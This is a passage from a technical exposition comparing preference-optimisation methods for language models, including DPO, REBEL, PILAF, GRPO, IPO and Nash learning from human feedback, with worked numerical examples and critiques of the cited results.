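The logistic function matters more when the rewards are far apart. Suppose the true gap is 6 and the policy has overshot to an implicit gap of 12. The policy gradient corrects a mismatch of 6, but DPO corrects a mismatch of only σ(12) − σ(6) ≈ 0.0025, because both gaps imply near-certain preferences. Per unit of mismatch, this correction is about 600 times weaker than DPO's correction near zero. A policy trained with DPO can therefore remain far too confident about a pair for a long time, even with perfect data.

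### A squared loss that follows the policy gradient

The first row of the table shows an exact equality, and the proof takes one line. Draw y and y′ independently from π, hold them fixed, and differentiate L_sq = ½·E[ (Δr − Δr̂)² ]. Since ∇Δr̂ = β·( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ),

−∇L_sq = β·E_π[ ( Δr − Δr̂ )·( ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ) ] = 2β·∇J

Taking differences removes the value estimate v, which left an extra term in the equivalence between soft Q-learning and the policy gradient. The equality even holds for each sampled pair, where the squared loss gives 2β times the two-sample RLOO estimate.

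We have to hold the samples fixed. Otherwise the policy could lower the loss by no longer generating the responses whose rewards it fits badly.

The two gradients are guaranteed to have the same direction only at the policy that generated the pairs, so their directions can differ by the second step on the same batch. With fresh pairs at every step, the squared loss and J have the same stationary points, even if the model can't represent π*, but with a fixed dataset the stationary points generally differ unless the model can fit every gap. The gradients also differ in length by a factor of 2β, which a change of learning rate corrects.

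The two gradients can differ greatly in noise even when their average directions agree. At π_ref, a single label comparing B with A pushes by 0.5 in one direction or the other, with a mean of 0.231 and a standard deviation of 0.443. A scorer that outputs the gap of 1 directly has no such noise, although a learned scorer has other errors.

A squared loss on *labels* doesn't give the policy gradient. Generalized Preference Optimization, a family of losses proposed in 2024, replaces −log σ in the DPO loss with another convex function f. At π_ref, the average push on a pair is −f′(0)·(2p − 1), so every member of the family takes its first step in the same direction as DPO. The choice of f determines how the push changes as the implicit gap grows, and so affects the optimum, as with identity preference optimisation (IPO). But p is still σ(Δr) for any f, so the labels still depend on the reward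 gap through the logistic function. Following the policy gradient exactly requires the reward gaps themselves.

### REBEL and Contrastive Policy Gradient

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build a reinforcement learning algorithm from this squared loss. In round t, the current policy π_t generates pairs, a reward model scores them, and the next policy minimises

E[ ( (1/η)·( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_t(y′) ) ) − ( r(y) − r(y′) ) )² ]

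Here 1/η replaces β, and π_t replaces the fixed reference policy. An exact fit gives π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·r(y)), an update called mirror descent. In the running example with η = 1, the first round gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and the second gives (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), which is the target policy for β = 0.5. Each further round weakens the effective penalty, so the policy approaches one that always generates C. To maximise J instead, the reward must include the KL penalty relative to π_ref.

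Developers can't solve the regression exactly for a language model. One ordinary gradient step on it follows the policy gradient, because all the log-ratios start at zero. Gao and colleagues show that one step of the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces log π with a linear approximation and solves the resulting least-squares problem, follows the *natural* policy gradient. This is the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a parameter change alters the policy in KL divergence. In the example, this multiplication turns (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) into (−1, 0, 1). Adding the result to the logits of π_ref gives the probabilities (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The ordinary gradient moves rare responses slowly because it weights each response by its probability, and the natural gradient undoes that weighting.

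Gao and colleagues also prove a bound that does not assume an exact fit. After T rounds, the reward of the best policy found is at most O( √(1/T) + √(C·ε) ) below that of a comparison policy, where ε is the regression error on the sampled pairs. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies y′.

Their summarisation experiment comes close to testing the two differences between DPO and the policy gradient. They fine-tuned Pythia models on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones:

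| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed preference dataset | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO on the policy's own pairs | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Moving from a fixed dataset to fresh pairs gained 4.5 points for the small model and 9.4 for the larger one. Replacing the DPO loss with the squared loss gained a further 7.9 and 7.1. Each step changed more than one thing. In the first, the labels also changed, because humans labelled the fixed dataset and a reward model labelled the fresh pairs. In the second, iterative DPO had no information about the size of the gap between the scores, because the reward model always chose the higher-scoring response. Bradley–Terry labels would have provided some, because how often labellers disagree depends on the size of the gap.

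In a second comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO and with the first round of REBEL on the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five responses. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO, but the two were within half a point on Arena-Hard. Using the size of the reward gap seems to help, by an amount that varies with the task.

Contrastive Policy Gradient, which Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues published in the same year, also matches reward differences by least squares. It treats the response as a single action and needs no critic. It accepts any numerical reward, so it isn't limited to preferences. That is one reason *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train against ratings from a language model judge.

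### Choosing pairs that offset the logistic function

REBEL needs reward scores. When people supply only preference labels, the logistic function stays in the loss, but a careful choice of response pairs can offset its effect on the gradient. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampler that chooses pairs this way.

If the policy's gap is close to the true one, a first-order expansion gives

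σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) ≈ σ′(Δr̂)·( Δr − Δr̂ )

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is the unwanted factor, so the sampler should generate each pair in proportion to π(y)·π(y′)/σ′(Δr̂). This looks hard to arrange, but the logistic function satisfies

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z)

so the required distribution splits into parts that are easy to describe. Define two variants of the current policy:

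π⁺(y) = π(y)·exp( r̂(y) ) / Z⁺ and π⁻(y) = π(y)·exp( −r̂(y) ) / Z⁻

π⁺ exaggerates whatever training has changed since π_ref, and π⁻ reverses some of it. The sampler draws both responses from π with probability 1/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), and otherwise draws one from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. With a matching weight for each prompt, the DPO gradient then equals a negative multiple of ∇J plus an error that is second-order in the mismatch Δr − Δr̂.

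In the running example at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), π⁺ is (0.040, 0.066, 0.894) and π⁻ is π_ref. The sampler uses this pair two-thirds of the time, and the angle between DPO's direction and the policy gradient falls from 3.3° to 2.2°. At π_ref the angle doesn't fall, because r̂ is zero there and π⁺ and π⁻ both equal π.

The error can be large when the policy is far from the target. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* bounds it relative to the policy-gradient term by

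δ / ( 6√3·σ′(R_max + δ) )

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and δ is the largest mismatch. With R_max = 2 and δ = 0.5 this is about 0.7. With R_max = 10 and δ = 1 it is nearly 6,000. That is only a worst case, but single pairs can go badly wrong. If the true gap is 5 and the implicit gap is 10, the reweighted push is 146 when it should be 5. If the gaps are the other way round, it is 1. The same paper gives an example in which the policy class can't express π*, and online DPO with this sampler still ends at a worse policy than two-stage RLHF. In that case the mismatch never vanishes, so neither does the error.

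Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1. A reward model stood in for the labellers and answered only with preferences. These are the final values of J:

| Source of the pairs | Iterative DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from π_ref | −12.80 | −8.96 |
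| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

Iterative DPO collects a large batch of labels between rounds, while online DPO collects new labels at every step. PILAF gave the best J in both settings. In iterative DPO, it reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through training. It requires 50% more generation than ordinary sampling, but no more labels.

The results support the sampler more than they support the theory behind it. The practical version works token by token, drops the prompt weights, and replaces Z⁺ and Z⁻ with 1, on the assumption that a small β keeps exp(r̂) close to 1. But PILAF's final policy in the iterative setting had a divergence of 25 from π_ref. For a prompt with that divergence, the average implicit reward is 2.5, so Z⁺ is at least e^2.5, or about 12. The product Z⁺Z⁻ is always at least 1, so the exact sampler would use contrasting couples at least half the time, and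 possibly much more. Some of the gain may come from showing labellers more varied pairs. Comparing the gradient directions would settle this.

### REINFORCE as an off-policy method

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with the condition that the optimum of a KL-regularised objective must satisfy. From it they derive REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, which is the core of GRPO.

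Their objective penalises divergence from the current policy π_t, as in REBEL. At its optimum, the quantity a(y) = r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) is the same for every response. Yao and colleagues enforce this on K responses by minimising the sum of (a_i − a_j)² over all pairs. They then take a single gradient step from π_t. The log-ratios are zero there, so each pair contributes (r_i − r_j)·(∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)), up to a constant. Collecting the terms for each response gives

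Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)·( ∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j) ) = K·Σ_i (r_i − r̄)·∇log π(y_i)

where r̄ is the group mean. The right-hand side is the REINFORCE update, and nothing in the derivation says which policy generated the responses.

REINFORCE can fail when the data come from a different policy, as a counterexample from Yao and colleagues shows. Three actions have rewards (0, 0.8, 1), and an old policy with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) supplies all the data. The average reward is 0.58, so the update to the logits is (−0.174, 0.132, 0.042). This update stays the same at every step because neither the data nor the rewards change. The second action's logit grows fastest, so the policy converges to the second-best action.

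This happens because the single step leaves out a term. Fully minimising the squared loss on the same data, with a fixed reference policy, would rank the three actions correctly, because the growing implicit gaps would eventually cancel the push towards the second action. REINFORCE moves the reference along with the policy, which resets those gaps to zero at every step. The derivation shows that each step moves towards some regularised optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that the sequence of steps leads to a good policy.

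Something else must therefore limit how far the policy moves when the data are old. On grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Yao and colleagues removed GRPO's importance weights, the ratios that correct for old samples, and performance barely changed. Without clipping, training collapsed. A much wider clipping range sped up training in every setting except the one with purely offline data. Kimi's variant of policy mirror descent instead adds a penalty on ( log(π/π_old) )² to the REINFORCE loss, which restores a term that grows as the policy moves away from π_old.

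### GRPO as a sum over pairs

When rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO looks even more like a preference method. Suppose that m of the K responses are right and n are wrong. The mean reward is m/K and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K, so each right answer has an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Ignoring clipping, length normalisation and the KL term, the GRPO update is

( √(mn)/K ) · average over right–wrong pairs of ( ∇log π(y_right) − ∇log π(y_wrong) )

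*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) derives this form and concludes that GRPO is secretly DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the clipped objective as a sum over the same pairs. The factor in front of the sum is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of four answers, it is 0.43 when one is right, 0.5 when two are, and 0 when all four are right or all four are wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* observes that GRPO divides by this standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

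The DPO gradient on the same pairs would have the same terms as the GRPO gradient, but with different weights. GRPO weights every pair in a group equally, whereas DPO gives each pair the weight β·σ(−Δr̂), which shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two responses. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* and conclude that DPO "preserves the same optimization direction as GRPO".

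That conclusion holds for each pair but not for their sum. Suppose there are one right answer and two wrong ones, and the policy's implicit gap between the right answer and each wrong one is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. In the logits, GRPO's direction is proportional to (1, −0.5, −0.5) and DPO's to (0.518, −0.5, −0.018). These directions are 28° apart because DPO has almost stopped pushing down the second wrong answer.

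Truong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the shared terms don't lead to equal results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to plan the steps of an agent that searches the web and runs code. With DPO on complete attempts, the model solved 21.3% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants, compared with 33.1% with a version of GRPO. DPO also scored lower on the other three benchmarks in that comparison. Adding comparisons between intermediate steps put DPO ahead of GRPO on three of the four, and giving more weight to difficult pairs put it ahead on all four. The DPO runs used only the best and worst of four attempts, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

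Wu and colleagues reason that if GRPO works by contrasting responses, two per prompt should be enough. With K = 2, a response has advantage +1 if it is right and the other is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if they agree. If p is the chance of a right answer, a right response is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. By the same reasoning, a wrong response has an average advantage of −p. These averages equal the reward minus its true mean, with no division by the standard deviation. Two-sample GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the plain success rate and avoids the reweighting of prompts that larger groups cause.

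In their experiments, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. A single pair often provides no learning signal, because both answers are right or both are wrong. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 81% of groups of 16. But eight separate pairs use as many responses as one group of 16, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of those pairs is mixed.

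This result is more about REINFORCE than DPO. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two-sample update is ½·(r₁ − r₂)·(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)), which is two-sample RLOO. Unlike DPO's gradient, it contains no reference policy or logistic function. Wu and colleagues attribute its low noise to a positive correlation between the gradients of right and wrong answers. But the two answers are drawn independently for a given prompt, so that correlation is zero. The usual baseline argument explains the low noise instead.

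*ReNCE* (2026) objects that the contrastive reading doesn't specify a new objective and mainly yields GRPO with a smaller group. It also judges the existing comparisons between online DPO and GRPO inconclusive. One comparison tested only a model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model. Another found the two methods competitive, but both scored below 60% on a standard mathematics test.

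### Preference variance

The policy gradient nearly vanishes for a prompt whose likely responses all have the same reward. DPO with pairs from the current policy has a similar weakness, and Guo and colleagues measure it by *preference variance*, the variance of the preference probability across pairs of sampled responses. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces near-identical answers and preferences close to one half, so its preference variance is low. A request for help with hacking can produce anything from a refusal to full instructions, so its variance is high. They state the bound

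‖∇L_DPO‖ ≤ 8β·L·G·PVar^(1/3)

where L and G are the length and sensitivity terms from the policy-gradient bound, and PVar is the preference variance under the policy's own implicit rewards.

With that definition, the bound fails at the start of training. All implicit rewards are zero at π_ref, so PVar is zero, but the DPO gradient in the running example is (−0.145, 0.042, 0.104). The variance has to be that of the labellers' preferences. A valid bound then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as it did for the policy gradient. For pairs from the current policy,

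‖∇L_DPO‖ ≤ β·√(2L)·G·√( E[(p − q)²] )

At π_ref every q is one half, so the expectation is the variance of p, which is 0.051 in the example. If we use the exact size of ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) instead of its bound, the inequality limits the gradient's length to 0.25, and the true length is 0.18. Later in training, the relevant quantity is how far the policy's preferences are from the labellers', so a prompt with high variance can have no gradient left.

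In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate preference variance with a separate reward model before training, which is closer to the valid version. Training on high-variance prompts produced better models than training on random or low-variance ones. On UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. One explanation is that the other prompts produce small gradients. Another is that labels are more reliable when one response is clearly better.

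Feng and colleagues show that a comparison is most informative when the two responses are of similar quality, provided that the responses also differ in how they depend on the parameters. This seems to contradict the previous recommendation, but the two apply at different stages of training. At π_ref, a pair's average push is proportional to p − ½, so pairs with clear preferences move the policy most. Near π*, the average push is almost zero for every pair, and a pair's usefulness depends on how precisely its labels reveal the remaining error. The share of labellers who prefer y changes with the reward gap at a rate of σ′(Δr), which is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.018 for a gap of 4. A dataset chosen for fast early progress may therefore suit the final adjustments poorly.

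## Optima when no reward function explains the preferences

Every optimum so far depends on the assumption that labellers' choices come from a reward. As Zeng and colleagues note, a reward function can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive, and the Bradley–Terry model also requires that, for any responses A, B and C, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

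The methods can be compared on the three responses of the running example, with a cycle of preferences in place of the rewards: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Here π_ref is uniform and β = 0.1.

### ΨPO and identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to two approximations in RLHF. One replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response. The other trusts the reward model on responses unlike those it was fitted on. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first. Their alternative, ΨPO, is an objective written directly in terms of preference probabilities:

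E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed sampling distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Since μ is fixed, the first term is just the expected value of a score for each response, namely the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′. The formula for π* therefore applies with this score as the reward.

If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)), the inverse of the logistic function, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. The average does not depend on y, so the optimum is π*, the target of RLHF and DPO. This equivalence fails if the Bradley–Terry model does not hold.

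*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) takes Ψ(p) = p. The score is then the response's win rate against μ. If P is the matrix of preference probabilities, with ½ on the diagonal, the win rates are the entries of Pμ, and the optimum is

π ∝ π_ref·exp( Pμ/β )

IPO reaches this optimum with a squared loss on labelled pairs, where both responses come from μ:

L_IPO = E[ ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − ½ )² ]

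Each label sets a target of ½ for the implicit reward gap between the winner and the loser. If a share p of labellers prefer y to y′, the average target for the gap between y and y′ is p − ½. The loss is therefore a least-squares fit of Δr̂ to p − ½, with each pair weighted by μ(y)·μ(y′). Setting its derivative to zero gives r̂(y) = (Pμ)(y) plus a constant, which is the formula above.

IPO's target gap for a single pair never exceeds ½, even when all labellers agree, whereas DPO's becomes infinite. This difference is the basis of the argument for IPO over DPO, which is that DPO overfits when data is limited. The gap is measured relative to π_ref. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner if π_ref favoured the loser by a factor of more than e^(1/(2β)), or 148 at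 β = 0.1.

IPO and DPO have different optima even when a reward function explains the preferences. With the running example's original rewards, β = 1 and μ = π_ref, the IPO optimum is (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), which is much closer to π_ref than the DPO optimum π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Win rates differ by at most 1, so the same β regularises more strongly in IPO.

### What the methods do with a cycle

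Suppose now that the preferences are cyclic and the dataset oversamples A, with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A's win rate is 0.6·0.5 + 0.2·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.50, and the others follow in the same way:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against μ | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| IPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| DPO implicit reward | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.999 |

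C dominates because it beats A and the dataset oversamples A, not because the preferences as a whole favour it. Oversampling B instead would make A dominate, and uniform sampling would leave the policy at π_ref.

The DPO rows come from the condition for a minimum of the population loss, that for every response y

Σ μ(y′)·σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ) = (Pμ)(y)

where the sum runs over y′. The fitted Bradley–Terry model has to reproduce each response's overall win rate, though not the individual preference probabilities. For this cycle the solution is 0, −log 2 and log 2. A tabular reward model fitted to the same comparisons would learn the same three numbers, so two-stage RLHF has the same optimum as DPO here too.

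The left-hand side increases with r̂(y), so DPO's implicit rewards always have the same order as the win rates, and therefore as IPO's rewards. The two methods differ in the size of the gaps between rewards. For preferences near one half, DPO's gaps are about four times as large as IPO's, because the logistic function has slope ¼ at zero. At β = 0.4, DPO's policy would be (0.15, 0.03, 0.83), nearly the same as IPO's at β = 0.1.

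### Which rankings survive the sampling

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, ask whether IPO puts the responses in a sensible order, taking π_ref as uniform so that it doesn't affect the order. They test three requirements from the theory of voting:

- If one response beats every other by majority (a *Condorcet winner*), it should get the highest probability.
- Every member of the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, should get more probability than any outsider.
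- If majorities put the responses in a consistent order, the policy should preserve it.

For any sampling distribution fixed in advance, some set of preferences violates all three. With uniform sampling, the construction uses a first response that beats each of the other two 58% of the time, and a second that beats the third 92% of the time. The first is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 0.556, but the second averages 0.611 and gets more probability, because its large margin over the third outweighs its narrow loss to the first. DPO orders responses by the same win rates, so it fails on the same examples.

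Sampling that depends on the preferences can satisfy the first two requirements. If nearly all samples are the Condorcet winner, it is mostly compared with itself, so its win rate is about ½, and every other response wins less than half the time. For a Smith set, the minimax theorem guarantees a mixture of members against which each member wins at least half the time, while responses outside the set win less than half. Adding a little uniform sampling gives every response some chance of appearing without changing these results.

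Choosing such a distribution requires already knowing most of the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences as comparisons arrive, but they leave the procedure to future work.

Preserving a whole order is harder. Suppose the best of four responses beats each of the others 51% of the time, while the second and third each beat every response below them 99% of the time. If the dataset consists almost entirely of the fourth response, the best one ranks third. For some consistent orders, no sampling distribution that includes every response recovers them.

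IPO preserves the preference order for every μ if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition. IPO also meets some weaker requirements for any preferences and every μ. For example, strengthening the preference for i over j never lowers i's probability relative to j's.

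### Skewed sampling and concentration

Even when the sampling distribution can't change the order of responses, it can change the gaps between them. For example, consider two good responses with rewards 1 and 0 and many bad ones with reward −5, under Bradley–Terry preferences. The good responses beat a bad one 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so those comparisons barely separate them. Against either good response, their win rates differ by 23.1 percentage points. If 90% of samples are bad and the rest are split evenly between the two good responses, IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other good one by 1.3. If only half are bad, it multiplies them by 3.2.

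Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. Moving μ towards better responses widens the gap between i and j if, for every m, the average difference in their win probabilities is at least as large against the top m responses as against all responses. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition for any two responses in a small, well-separated group of good responses whose rewards exceed those of a long tail by more than 3·log 2, or about 2.1.

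They suggest that DPO behaves similarly, but their results limit the comparison. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the choice of μ doesn't affect DPO's optimum as long as μ has full support, so in the example above DPO fits a gap of 1 whatever the share of bad responses. They prove that under any other preferences μ does affect the optimum, even with unlimited data. Their theorem on concentration covers only small changes to μ and a weighted sum of gaps, and its error term is negligible only when the gaps are large.

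### Refreshing the data and the reference

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest model and sometimes making it the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two numbers between 0 and 1. In round t, a share λ of the samples comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed distribution μ₀. The reference is a geometric mixture, proportional to π_t^α·π_ref^(1−α). Solving IPO exactly in each round gives

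log π_{t+1} = α·log π_t + (1−α)·log π_ref + Pμ_t/β + constant

where μ_t = λπ_t + (1−λ)μ₀.

**Oscillation.** With the cyclic preferences, β = 0.1, a fixed reference (α = 0) and fully on-policy sampling (λ = 1), the policies are:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

Each round favours whatever beats the previous favourite. For a three-way cycle in which each winner has probability ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is unstable if

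α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

In the example, a = 0.4 and the left-hand side is 5.3. If the reference is always the latest policy (α = 1), any on-policy sampling makes the process unstable, however large β is.

For any preferences over K responses, the process converges to a single policy from any starting point if α + λ(K−1)/(4β) < 1. Here K − 1 can be replaced by the largest number of opponents against which any one response's preference probability differs from ½. For a language model, K is extremely large, so the condition is useful only if almost all pairs are exact ties.

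A different measure of distance removes K. If the log-probabilities of two policies differ by at most ε, up to a constant, the absolute differences between their probabilities sum to at most ε. Win rates against the two policies then differ by at most ε/2. One round therefore shrinks the distance whenever α + λ/(2β) < 1, or

β(1−α) > λ/2

For fully on-policy sampling, this guarantee requires β(1−α) > ½, which restricts the limiting policy to changing the reference odds between any two responses by a factor of less than e², or about 7.4.

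**Collapse.** Strongly transitive preferences raise a different problem. If α = 1, the best response gains in every round until the policy always generates it, provided that neighbouring responses in the order aren't exactly tied. If α < 1, any policy at which the process settles satisfies

π ∝ π_ref·exp( Pμ/(β(1−α)) )

so partly refreshing the reference amounts to lowering β to β(1−α). With the running example's original preferences, μ fixed at π_ref and β = 1, one round of IPO gives (0.427, 0.317, 0.256). With α = 0.9, repeated rounds approach (0.034, 0.176, 0.789).

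That example uses no on-policy data, although Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the factor λ/(β(1−α)). The λ comes from a slip in their proof, which multiplies the win-rate gap by λ even though μ_t already accounts for λ. Their lower bound on the best response's probability also omits π_ref, and it can fail if π_ref gives that response very little probability. Their qualitative conclusion that the policy concentrates as β(1−α) approaches zero still holds for any fixed π_ref.

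DPO's instability condition is IPO's with a replaced by 4a, because DPO's gaps are larger. In the example, with α = 0 and λ = 1, DPO oscillates for β up to 0.92 and IPO only for β below 0.23. The condition that guarantees stability is also much stricter for DPO, requiring β to be more than 128 for four responses, a uniform μ₀, α = 0 and λ = ½. DPO can also collapse. Under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO at β = 1 with α = 0.5 approaches (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the target policy for β = 0.5, regardless of the sampling.

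### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in scores. Of the resulting preference matrices, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive, and they set the rest aside. They then ran the update equation for 3,000 rounds on each remaining matrix, without training a language model.

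On the cyclic matrices, raising either α or λ/β made the oscillations stronger on average, although the amount varied widely. On one matrix, the oscillations persisted at α = 0.9 and λ/β = 0.4, and also at α = 0.45 and λ/β = 8. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either quantity drove the final policy's entropy towards zero. But when λ was varied separately from β, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the entropy, which is further evidence that λ doesn't belong in the collapse factor. For DPO, oscillations depended strongly on β and λ but only weakly on α. The same patterns appeared when each preference was estimated from five simulated labels.

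The simulations confirm how the equations behave on varied inputs, but they provide little evidence of how often human preferences are cyclic. The 118 cycles arose because different pairs were judged on different attributes, whereas a real labeller would probably weigh several attributes in every comparison.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If the optimum depends on the opponents in the dataset, we need a principled way to choose them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the opponent another policy that is also trying to win. They fit a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer, and use it to define a game. One player chooses π, the other chooses π′, and the first player's payoff is

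P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. The second player's payoff is one minus this. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy, and that policy is the IPO optimum against itself:

π ∝ π_ref·exp( Pπ/β )

For the cycle with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is uniform. With π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 0.1, it is about (0.39, 0.27, 0.34). The solution no longer depends on the dataset's sampling distribution, though the preference model still has to be accurate for the responses the policy generates.

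Without the penalty, the equilibrium always generates the Condorcet winner if there is one. With the penalty, the winner may not be the most likely response. In the earlier example of a narrow Condorcet winner with a uniform reference, the winner gets the highest probability only if β is below about 0.36.

**The Nash-MD update.** Solving for the best reply to the latest policy in every round produces the oscillation in the table above. Munos and colleagues instead take limited steps with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Each round first moves the current policy slightly towards the reference, using a step size η:

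π̃_t ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ)·π_ref^(ηβ)

The next policy then tilts this mixture towards the responses that beat it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y)·exp( η·P(y ≻ π̃_t) )

With a uniform reference, the two steps leave the equilibrium policy unchanged. Munos and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies and suitable step sizes, the latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. Many game-solving algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of all their policies. That average would be awkward to use for a language model, because averaging parameters doesn't average the response probabilities.

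Chen and colleagues' iterated IPO can reach the same equilibrium if each round changes the policy by a small enough amount. With λ = 1, it can settle only at the Nash equilibrium for a penalty of β(1−α). On the cycle, β = 0.1 and α = 0 give the oscillation above. Using β = 0.5 and α = 0.8 keeps β(1−α) at 0.1, but a policy near uniform now gets about 8% closer to uniform each round. The failure in the table is therefore due to steps that are too large, and refreshing the reference helps fix it as long as some weight stays on the original reference.

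### Online IPO as self-play

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a result of Calandriello and colleagues (2024) that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD. The squared-loss gradient from the previous section shows why they are related. When both responses come from the current policy, P(y ≻ y′) − ½ takes the place of Δr, and the descent direction is a multiple of

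E[ ( P(y ≻ π) − r̂(y) )·∇log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient of the regularised objective, with each response's win rate against the current policy as its reward. Online IPO is therefore *self-play*, in which the policy improves against a copy of itself that is updated after every step. For a tabular policy with full support, the gradient is zero only at the Nash equilibrium.

The equivalence is exact for the version of Nash-MD's gradient method that uses the current policy as the opponent. Nash-MD itself uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent, and IPO-MD, a variant by Calandriello and colleagues, samples its pairs from such a mixture.

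Self-play has no fixed objective to maximise. A policy's average win rate against itself is always ½, whether the policy is improving or going in circles, so developers have to measure progress against fixed opponents. Self-play also doesn't converge automatically. For the cycle, the preferences push the policy around the equilibrium while the KL penalty pulls it towards the equilibrium, so small steps converge only because β is positive.

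Self-play can use methods other than IPO's loss or Nash-MD's update. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When both players learn this way, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

### The case for keeping a scalar reward

A scalar reward takes less compute and is simpler to use than a preference model. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28 evaluations of a preference model. The reward also stays fixed as the policy changes, so J has a single maximum and training can't cycle. Where an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong, a preference model adds nothing. Even IPO maximises a scalar reward when μ is fixed, which is the win rate against μ.

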